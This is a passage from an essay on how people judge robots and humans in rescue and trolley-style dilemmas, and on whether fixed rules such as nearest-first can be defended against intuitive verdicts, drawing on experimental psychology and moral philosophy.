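Much of the earlier research used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Diverting the trolley saves more lives, but it is also the only option that requires action. Participants who approve of leaving the trolley alone may object to sacrificing one person for the others, or they may be more lenient towards someone who does nothing. Similarly, participants who disapprove of a robot that does nothing may want it to save more lives, or they may see no point in having a robot that doesn't act.

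The boat story avoids this confusion because the lifeguard rescues someone either way and doesn't kill anyone. Participants who prefer to save the fisherman can't be showing that they prefer doing nothing. But the participants never judge a lifeguard who saves nobody, as the A-robot did in 14 of its 33 runs. The trolley experiments come closer to that case.

The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues set a version of the trolley problem in a coal mine. A repairman or a repair robot sees a train without brakes carrying four miners towards a wall. Switching the train onto a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there. Participants read what the repairman or robot did, then used a slider to rate how much blame he or it deserved, from none to the most possible. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, by Scheutz and Malle, gives the results of an early version of the experiment,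 published in 2015. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports three further experiments, in which some participants also saw drawings of the robot.

| Experiment | Human switches | Human does nothing | Robot switches | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 version | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| First follow-up, mechanical-looking robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third follow-up, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
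| Third follow-up, mechanical-looking robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

In Malle and Scheutz's summary, people blame robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting. That is true of the two rows with a mechanical-looking robot. In the 2015 version, however, people blamed the robot more for acting than for doing nothing, though the difference was much smaller than for the human.

The figures also suggest that people mainly excuse the robot for sacrificing the one miner. In the three follow-up rows, the robot gets 16 to 27 points less blame than the human for switching the train, but only 4 to 7 points more for doing nothing. However, some participants set the slider to zero because they thought a robot could not be blamed. This lowers both of the robot's averages, so people who hold robots responsible may condemn its inaction more than the table suggests.

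The pattern is fragile. The second follow-up had 941 participants, more than either of the others, and did not reproduce it. The pattern also disappeared when the drawing showed a humanoid robot, which participants blamed in much the same way as the human. This is hard to reconcile with the lifeguard experiments, where a human-like appearance or mind made people judge a robot less like a human. The experiments used stories and questions that were too different to show why the results differed.

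*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that people in both the United States and Japan placed greater blame on robots that failed to intervene. The two countries differed more in whether people would judge a robot at all. In one Japanese sample, 16% of those asked about the robot rejected it as a target of moral judgement, compared with an average of 32% in the earlier American experiments.

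### Blaming a robot that saves nobody

The repair robot that does nothing might be excused, because it could save the four miners only by killing somebody. But the A-robot could have saved one proxy without harming the other, so one might expect people to blame it at least as much.

On the other hand, the A-robot was trying to help. Komatsu and colleagues explain that when people assign blame, they consider whether the agent broke a norm intentionally and whether it could have prevented the violation. The A-robot did not choose to lose both proxies, and with its program it could hardly have done otherwise. Its designers could have added a tie-breaker, so people who saw it waver until both proxies fell might well blame the designers instead.

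Blaming the designers might also make people blame the robot less. *Who's to Blame?*, a set of three studies by Meier, Wylie and Laham from 2025, found that when participants blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, whether the agents were humans or machines. The studies used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two studies, participants blamed agents who broke a norm more than those who followed it, and this difference was about the same for humans and machines. That seems to conflict with the lifeguard experiments, but the extra disapproval of robots in those experiments was small and could easily fail to appear in other studies.

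*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments and concludes that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. If so, a robot that tried to save two people and lost both would get little credit for trying. But people don't judge outcomes only by the number of survivors, since participants in the first lifeguard experiment did not prefer the robot to save the two boaters.

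### How wording changes the verdict

Small changes to a story can remove or even reverse the difference in how people judge robots and humans. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the mine story for 199 participants so that the train slowed because it hit the single miner. His death was now the means of saving the four, whereas the earlier story had presented it as a side effect. Participants judged the robot and the repairman similarly, with average blame of 41.6 for switching the train and 21.5 for doing nothing. The new version also emphasised that the four could be saved, so the researchers could not be sure which change was responsible.

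The order of the questions also mattered. When participants judged the repairman first, 14% thought he was wrong to do nothing, compared with 35% when they had just judged a robot in the same position. The comparison with a robot apparently made people expect more of the repairman.

In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants at first rated a human's action as more intentional when it had bad consequences. After the researchers removed wording about the agents' mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, participants rated the actions of both humans and robots as more intentional when the consequences were good.

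Other researchers have found the opposite of Malle's pattern. According to PsyPost's *new scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of ai agents*, participants in one experiment thought it less permissible and more blameworthy for an AI to act in the trolley problem than for a human. This difference did not appear in the footbridge version, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push somebody in front of it.

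These experiments also share some weaknesses. The readers are safe at a computer with time to think, they know from the story exactly what will happen, and no real robot is involved. They might react differently after watching a robot pass by a drowning friend. Malle and Scheutz expect attitudes to change as robots become more common, so results from 2015 may not describe people today. A high approval score also shows only that people accept a choice, which could still be wrong.

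Some people may object to the robot making the choice at all. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which participants did not want machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because machines lack a complete mind. In the lifeguard experiments, people rated a decision that the robot had already made, so they could approve of its saving the fisherman and still prefer a human to be in charge.

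### Nearest, most at risk or most lives

None of these experiments compares nearest-first with highest-risk-first. Komatsu and colleagues describe a similar case in their introduction, where a rescue robot at a damaged nuclear power plant must choose between a badly injured worker far away and a less seriously injured one nearby. They ask what norms such a robot should follow, but their experiments use the mine story, which doesn't involve distance.

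The evidence on saving the most lives is better. Participants favoured this when innocence was not a factor, and Sundvall and colleagues cite a worldwide survey in which people wanted driverless cars to save the largest number, even if that meant sacrificing the passengers. The closest evidence on the other rules comes from medicine. The Jordanian survey found considerable support for treating the sickest first, and the American liver studies suggest some sympathy for a lottery.

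People in the medical surveys were deciding how to share out treatment, with no robot involved. Their preferences may carry over to robots, since innocence and numbers affected judgements of robots and humans in the same direction in the lifeguard experiments. In the experiments on distance, nearness made no difference to people's sense of obligation when other factors were equal. People might therefore care little about saving the nearest person first if they knew that help would work just as well further away.

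To test this, researchers would have to state each person's chance of rescue. Suppose participants learn only that Ana is near the robot and in little danger, while Cem is further away and about to fall. Those who choose Ana may favour the nearest person, or they may have guessed that the robot will reach Cem too late. If researchers told participants that the robot had an 80% chance of saving whichever person it went to, that guess would no longer explain the choice. In a second version, they could lower Cem's chance to 10% and see how many of the people who had chosen him switch to Ana.

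It would also help to ask some participants about the rule before they hear about any accident, and others about a single accident in which the robot followed it. Bystanders who like predictable robots might approve of the nearest-first rule in advance but condemn the robot if Ben falls after it goes to Ana.

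## Why a fixed rule is hard to defend against intuitive judgements

Someone who approves of the nearest-first rule in advance, then condemns the robot for leaving Ben to fall, has to give something up. She can withdraw her approval of the rule, or she can decide that the robot was right to go to Ana, however bad it looked. An argument from counterexamples tells her to drop the rule, and it threatens every other fixed rule too. It has three premises:

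1. A rule is defensible only if its verdicts fit people's considered judgements about the cases the robot will meet.
2. Every simple rule has a case in which considered judgement rejects its verdict.
3. Adding exceptions to a rule either never ends or brings back the judgement that designers wanted the rule to replace.

An intuitive judgement is a verdict on a particular case that someone reaches without deriving it from a principle. It is also a considered judgement if they still hold it after thinking calmly about the facts.

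Many cases support the second premise. A robot following the nearest-first rule passes over Ben, and one following the highest-risk-first rule chases Cem when it can hardly ever catch him. A robot that aimed to save both would give up a certain rescue of one person for a 1% chance of rescuing two. Even under the expected-benefit rule, the robot leaves the same wheelchair user behind every time.

### Judging a rule by its results

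A single counterexample refutes a claim about all cases. If a philosopher holds that helping the nearest person first is always right, Ben's case shows that she is wrong. But designers can install the rule without believing that it is always right, since they need it only as a guide to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) compares such guides to investment advice like "have a diversified portfolio". An investor who diversifies and misses the best share of the year has no reason to stop diversifying.

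A rescue rule is a guide, so its defenders can ask critics to judge it by its results over many emergencies, much as a rule-consequentialist would. This is a good reply to a critic who has to search for bizarre cases to fault the rule. Designers can reasonably accept a rule that goes wrong only when, for example, two people fall off the same ladder.

The reply is weaker when the bad case is common and the designers know how to avoid it. The number of people nearest-first saves is a reason to prefer it to having no robot, but not to prefer it to a better rule. So a more modest version of the first premise still holds. A rule is hard to defend if the robot could just as easily follow another one whose results people would reject less often on reflection. Ben's family might accept the explanation that nobody could have built a robot that would have chosen better, but they can't be given that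 explanation if somebody could have built one.

### Verdicts that may deserve distrust

The argument also assumes that people's verdicts are good evidence about what a robot should do. Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene think many of them are not. They make debunking arguments, in which they trace a verdict to its cause, claim that the cause has no moral importance, and conclude that the verdict is not evidence.

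Greene's main example is the contrast between diverting a trolley with a switch and pushing somebody off a footbridge to stop it. In a 2001 brain-imaging study, he and his colleagues found that dilemmas involving close personal harm, like the footbridge, engaged areas associated with emotion more than dilemmas like the switch did. In later experiments, people objected much less when a switch dropped the man through a trapdoor than when someone pushed him. The man dies either way, so Greene doubts that the stronger reaction is a response to anything that matters.

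Singer added an evolutionary explanation in his 2005 article *Ethics and Intuitions*. Our ancestors could kill each other only at close range, so people evolved an aversion to hitting and pushing but not to throwing switches. He would set these reactions aside and rely instead on the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, which he doesn't think evolution explains in the same way.

The philosopher Selim Berker objected that the argument itself depends on an intuition. Brain scans can't show that the difference between pushing someone and dropping them through a trapdoor is morally irrelevant, so anyone making the argument has to judge that it is. This objection seems right, but it doesn't make every intuitive verdict trustworthy. In the coal-mine experiments, some verdicts changed with the order of the questions, and hardly anyone would defend a verdict that changes for that reason.

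The judgement that the robot should go to Ben rather than Ana is hard to debunk, because it rests on how much more likely he is to fall, which few people would call irrelevant. A judgement in favour of Cem is easier to debunk, because the vivid sight of a man slipping over an edge may hold people's attention however small his chance of rescue. Researchers could test this by describing the yard twice with the same probabilities, once with Cem screaming and once without. If people chose him only when he screamed, they would have reason to doubt that choice. Debunking can remove some counterexamples, but it probably leaves each simple rule with at least one.

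### Why the exceptions may never end

Designers could respond to the remaining counterexamples by writing exceptions, but McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gives a reason to think that they would never finish. He thinks no adult's moral outlook fits into general principles, so a kind person can't be working out how to act just by applying such principles to the facts, as a program would. However thoughtfully someone wrote down their principles, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This could happen without their having changed their mind, because the rules never fully captured their outlook.

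Ranking her concerns in advance wouldn't help either. In one of McDowell's examples, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble because the friend's trouble stands out to her as the fact that matters. No list made beforehand could settle which fact should stand out in every situation. A lifeguard looking at the yard might notice that Ben has a dog on a lead and that the dog has already stopped at the trench, which a designer is unlikely to have thought of.

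McDowell thinks moral judgement can be consistent without a rule behind it. Many people feel that consistent judgement must come from a rule, even one nobody can state, and he calls this a prejudice. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a man told to keep adding 2 writes the right numbers up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and sees nothing odd in it. Nothing he had written up to 1000 ruled this out. We are confident that people won't do this because we share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. McDowell thinks moral judgement can be consistent on the same basis.

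This removes one reason for expecting a complete moral code, but it doesn't prove that there can't be one, which McDowell mostly treats as obvious to an unprejudiced reader. The example applies differently to a robot, since an engineer can read its program and predict that it will write 1002. Because the robot follows its program so reliably, it will also keep applying a bad rule when a person would stop and think.

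Jonathan Dancy takes the more radical view that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles. This view is called particularism, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles*, a review of his 2004 book of that name, credits him with giving the term common currency. His main argument is the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of something that looks red, which is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Reasons can change in a similar way in a rescue. A shout is usually a reason to go to the person shouting, but Spooner's shout in the river was a reason to go to the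 girl.

Holism would make it risky to program a robot to treat any feature as always counting the same way. But critics of particularism reply that the variation may itself follow rules, as it does in the formula for rescue benefit. Cem's baseline risk of 1 is a strong reason to go to him if the robot can catch him, and no reason if it can't. The importance of his risk depends on the context, as Dancy claims, but multiplying baseline risk by the chance of rescue captures that dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berker also argues that if no finite formula can turn reasons into an overall verdict, it becomes unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything.

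Richard Holton proposes a compromise in which principles contain a hidden clause, "that's it", meaning that no other principle supersedes this one given the facts. For example, if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong. A designer could likewise write "go to the nearest person in danger, if that's it". This rule is short and should have no counterexamples, but to apply it, the robot would have to work out whether anything else in the yard mattered, which is the question the designers wanted a rule to avoid. Holton also describes a view on which each moral truth is explained by some principle, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If that view is correct, the list of exceptions has no end.

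### Whether a robot needs moral judgement

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used uncodifiability to argue against autonomous weapons. According to the blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they argue that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles. Since nobody can, they conclude that no machine, however advanced, can exercise moral judgement. They leave open whether such judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom or something else, but they think a programmed robot can't have what it requires.

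According to the blog post, a machine may not need the list, since it could learn from a large set of sample cases without anyone writing the principles down. The post also expresses doubt that philosophers can show what is impossible in principle for an artificial intelligence.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that people are better off without the machine. Purves and his colleagues distinguish empirical, moral and practical mistakes. A robot makes an empirical mistake if it misreads Hana's heading, a moral mistake if it goes to Cem because its rule doesn't account for his chances, and a practical mistake if it picks the right person but decides too slowly to arrive in time. They concede that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do. The post imagines a soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks a wrong target 20% of the time, and it is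 hard to see why anyone should prefer him to a machine that has no moral judgement but picks a wrong target 5% of the time.

Purves and his colleagues answer that just war theory requires combatants to act for the right reasons. That may be a good answer for weapons, but rescue has no obvious equivalent requirement. Someone about to fall into a trench would hardly refuse help because the helper had no moral reasons for giving it.

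### A fenced yard

Designers can also answer McDowell and Dancy by limiting the situations the robot can face. McDowell is writing about a whole conception of how to live, whereas a rescue robot might work in one fenced yard with one trench, no vehicles and only adults who have had safety training. If only five yes-or-no features could matter there, a committee could discuss all 32 combinations in an afternoon.

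Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so sixteen features give 65,536. Dennis and colleagues' software checked that many cases for the 2014 robot's engine, but only against a property the researchers had already chosen. To write a list of exceptions, people would first have to decide the right verdict in each case. A finite list can therefore be far too long, and the fence helps mainly by keeping the number of relevant features small.

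Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge believe that morality in general has this kind of order. They point out that people with practical wisdom reliably judge new cases, and argue that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons and a finite number of conditions determine when they do. Mark Schroeder replies that they assume too much about how far practical wisdom extends. The designers of the yard don't need to resolve this disagreement, because the fence limits what can happen whether or not morality has such a pattern.

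But sooner or later a child will climb the fence, so the designers need an instruction for situations they didn't plan for. Most machines can simply stop, but if a rescue robot stops, the child may fall. The robot would probably do better to shout, alert a person and keep following its ordinary rule in the meantime.

### Three verdicts that form a circle

People's judgements can conflict even in a small yard. Suppose Alma, Bo and Cleo are each near a different pit. The robot has time to save only one of them, and it is certain to save whichever one it chooses.

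| Person | Distance | Baseline risk | Severity of a fall (Bo's fall = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | 2 m | 0.5 | 2 |
| Bo | 4 m | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cleo | 6 m | 0.7 | 3 |

The order is Alma, Bo, Cleo by nearness; Bo, Cleo, Alma by risk of falling; and Cleo, Alma, Bo by vulnerability, meaning how badly a fall would hurt them. Suppose people compare two of them at a time and prefer whoever ranks higher on two of the three counts. They choose Alma over Bo, because Alma is nearer and more vulnerable. They choose Bo over Cleo, because Bo is nearer and more likely to fall. They choose Cleo over Alma, because Cleo is more likely to fall and more vulnerable. Each choice sounds sensible, but together they form a cycle, so no single ranking of the three can match them all.

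In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections, with voters in place of the three counts. No fixed ranking can match all three verdicts, because whoever it puts first would lose to one of the others when only those two are compared. Even if all three verdicts were carefully considered, requiring a rule to fit them would rule out every ranking, including the best one.

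If a robot copied these verdicts, comparing people in pairs as it detected them and keeping the winner each time, it would always choose the last person it detected. If it kept comparing them while it drove, it would turn from Alma to Cleo, then to Bo, then back to Alma, even if its measurements had no noise.

The simplest solution is to give up one of the verdicts, probably the preference for Bo over Cleo. Multiplying risk by severity gives 1.0 for Alma, 0.9 for Bo and 2.1 for Cleo. Ranking them Cleo, Alma, Bo overturns only that preference and keeps the other two verdicts. The preference relied on 2 m of distance, which makes no difference here, and a gap of 0.2 in risk, but Cleo's fall would be three times as bad as Bo's.

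Counting who leads on each factor ignores the size of the lead. Suppose the severities were 1.1 for Alma, 1 for Bo and 1.2 for Cleo. The order by vulnerability would be the same, but the products would be 0.55 for Alma, 0.9 for Bo and 0.84 for Cleo. Bo would come first, and the verdict to give up would be the preference for Alma over Bo.

Someone could instead keep all three verdicts and accept that the right choice depends on who else is present. The robot would go to Alma if only she and Bo were in danger, but draw lots if Cleo was in danger too. Bo's chance of rescue would then rise from zero to one in three only because Cleo had walked up to a pit.

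It is sometimes reasonable for a choice between two options to depend on what other options are available. In Horton's case of the two children, being able to reach the second child matters because it lets you save both. Cleo's arrival doesn't change what the robot can do for Alma or Bo, so it is hard to see why her arrival should strengthen Bo's claim against Alma's. In this case, giving up a verdict seems better than accepting that dependence.

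We don't know whether people would judge rescues in a circle, favouring A over B, B over C, and C over A. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people choose between gambles this way. The lifeguard experiments compared only two parties at a time, so they could not have revealed such a circle.

### Revising rules and verdicts together

When a rule conflicts with an intuitive judgement, either may need to change. People start with a rule and their considered judgements. Where the two conflict, they change whichever they have less reason to trust, and they continue until the rule and the judgements fit. The philosopher John Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

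Suppose a team of designers starts with nearest-first and counts anyone with a baseline risk of at least 0.2 as being in danger. They test the rule on the yard with the trench, where it sends the robot to Ana. They all think the robot should go to Ben, and they still think so after studying the probabilities and swapping the names. So they raise the threshold to 0.5, and the robot now goes to Ben, who is nearer than Cem. One designer objects that Cem is already slipping. When she hears that the robot would catch him only one time in ten, she withdraws her objection, so the team has now revised a verdict as well as the rule.

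In the second round, the team tries the case of Dora and Emil. Under the new rule, the robot still starts with Dora, who is nearer, and loses Emil when it could have saved both. Nobody on the team wants to defend that result, so they rewrite the rule. The robot now considers everyone with a baseline risk of at least 0.5, chooses the order that lets it reach the most of them in time, and uses nearness only to break ties. Then they recheck the earlier cases, since a repair can spoil a correct result, and find that Ben still comes before Ana and Cem.

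Next the team considers the case with one person to the west and three to the east, where the new rule sends the robot east. A designer who agrees with Taurek wants to toss a coin. Her colleagues reply that workers who didn't know which group they would be in would all have chosen to save the larger one. She may be persuaded and give up her verdict. If not, most of the team agrees on the case, but the team as a whole hasn't reached equilibrium.

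The rule is already open to a third round of objections. It would not count three people standing together with a risk of 0.45 each, so the robot would instead help one person with a risk of 0.5. If rescues always worked, the robot would give up a total benefit of 1.35 for one of 0.5.

The rule at first compared distances, but it now requires the robot to predict whom it can reach in time, which makes it largely outcome-based. The premise that exceptions bring back the judgement behind a rule was therefore partly right, but most of the judgement they brought back here was forecasting, which a robot can do.

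Critics of the method suspect that it only makes people's prejudices consistent. Teams that start with different verdicts can end with different coherent rules. If a team cared as much about innocence as the participants in the lifeguard experiments did, its rule might require the robot to investigate who caused the accident. One answer is to widen the equilibrium to include general moral theories and evidence about where the verdicts come from, such as Greene's experiments. This gives the team more reasons to drop a bad verdict, but it doesn't guarantee that every team will reach the same rule.

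### What designers can still choose

Even a team that has reached equilibrium has to turn its judgements into a program. The program could use a strict priority order, in which the robot compares people on the most important factor and uses the next one only to break a tie. This is easy to inspect, but a tiny difference can determine the choice. If risk came first, and Bo's risk were 0.701 and Cleo's 0.700, the robot would choose Bo, although Cleo's fall would be three times as bad.

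The natural repair is to treat risks within 0.1 of each other as equal and then choose the nearer person, but this can create another circle. Suppose three people, from nearest to furthest, have risks of 0.70, 0.78 and 0.86. The robot chooses the nearest over the middle one, and the middle one over the furthest, because each pair differs by only 0.08. But it chooses the furthest over the nearest, because the furthest person's risk is 0.16 higher. The margin used for commitment doesn't have this problem if the robot gives each person a single score that doesn't change, because it then switches only to people with higher scores.

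Combining weighted factors into one score per person avoids circular rankings. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a mistake in them will affect every emergency. Inspectors can at least see the weights and argue about them. Dancy would object that a fixed weight makes a factor count the same way everywhere. Multiplying factors, as the rescue-benefit formula does, answers part of his objection, but it won't help with a feature the designers never thought of.

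A program could also learn the weights from human verdicts, so designers wouldn't have to state them. But it would also learn the effects of anything that influenced those verdicts, including the wording and order of the questions. If the pairwise verdicts on Alma, Bo and Cleo were circular, a program that gave each person one score could match at most two of the three verdicts. A program that learned each pair separately could match all three, but its choices would then be circular too.

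A robot can also apply several principles and treat conflicts between them as a warning. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes software that does this. Its utilitarian principle permits only the action with the greatest total utility. Its Pareto principle forbids an action if another would be better in some respect and worse in none. In the paper's example of an overloaded boat, all four people will drown unless the crew throws the heaviest one overboard. The Pareto principle forbids doing nothing, because the heaviest person dies either way. In the trolley problem, the utilitarian principle permits only diverting the trolley, but the Pareto principle permits both options, because each kills someone the other would spare.

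If one person is in danger to the west and three to the east, the utilitarian principle would require the robot to go east, while the Pareto principle would permit either direction. But both would forbid losing everyone when the robot could have saved one person without making anyone else worse off, so the 14 failed runs in 2014 were wrong under both principles for the same reason. Lindner and colleagues suggest that when principles conflict, a robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate and ask people what they think is right. In their models, each consequence either happens or doesn't, so designers would have to extend the models to represent Ana's 30% risk of falling.

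Asking a person works only if there is time. If the robot needs 5 seconds to reach someone who will fall in 20, an operator has at most 15 seconds to answer. In one of its failed runs, the A-robot had less than 5 seconds, which might barely have given an operator time to look at the screen. The robot can sometimes gain time by driving to a point from which it can still reach either person. But a hurried operator is likely to give the kind of quick reaction that Greene and Singer distrust, and if she doesn't answer in time, the robot will have to fall back on a rule.
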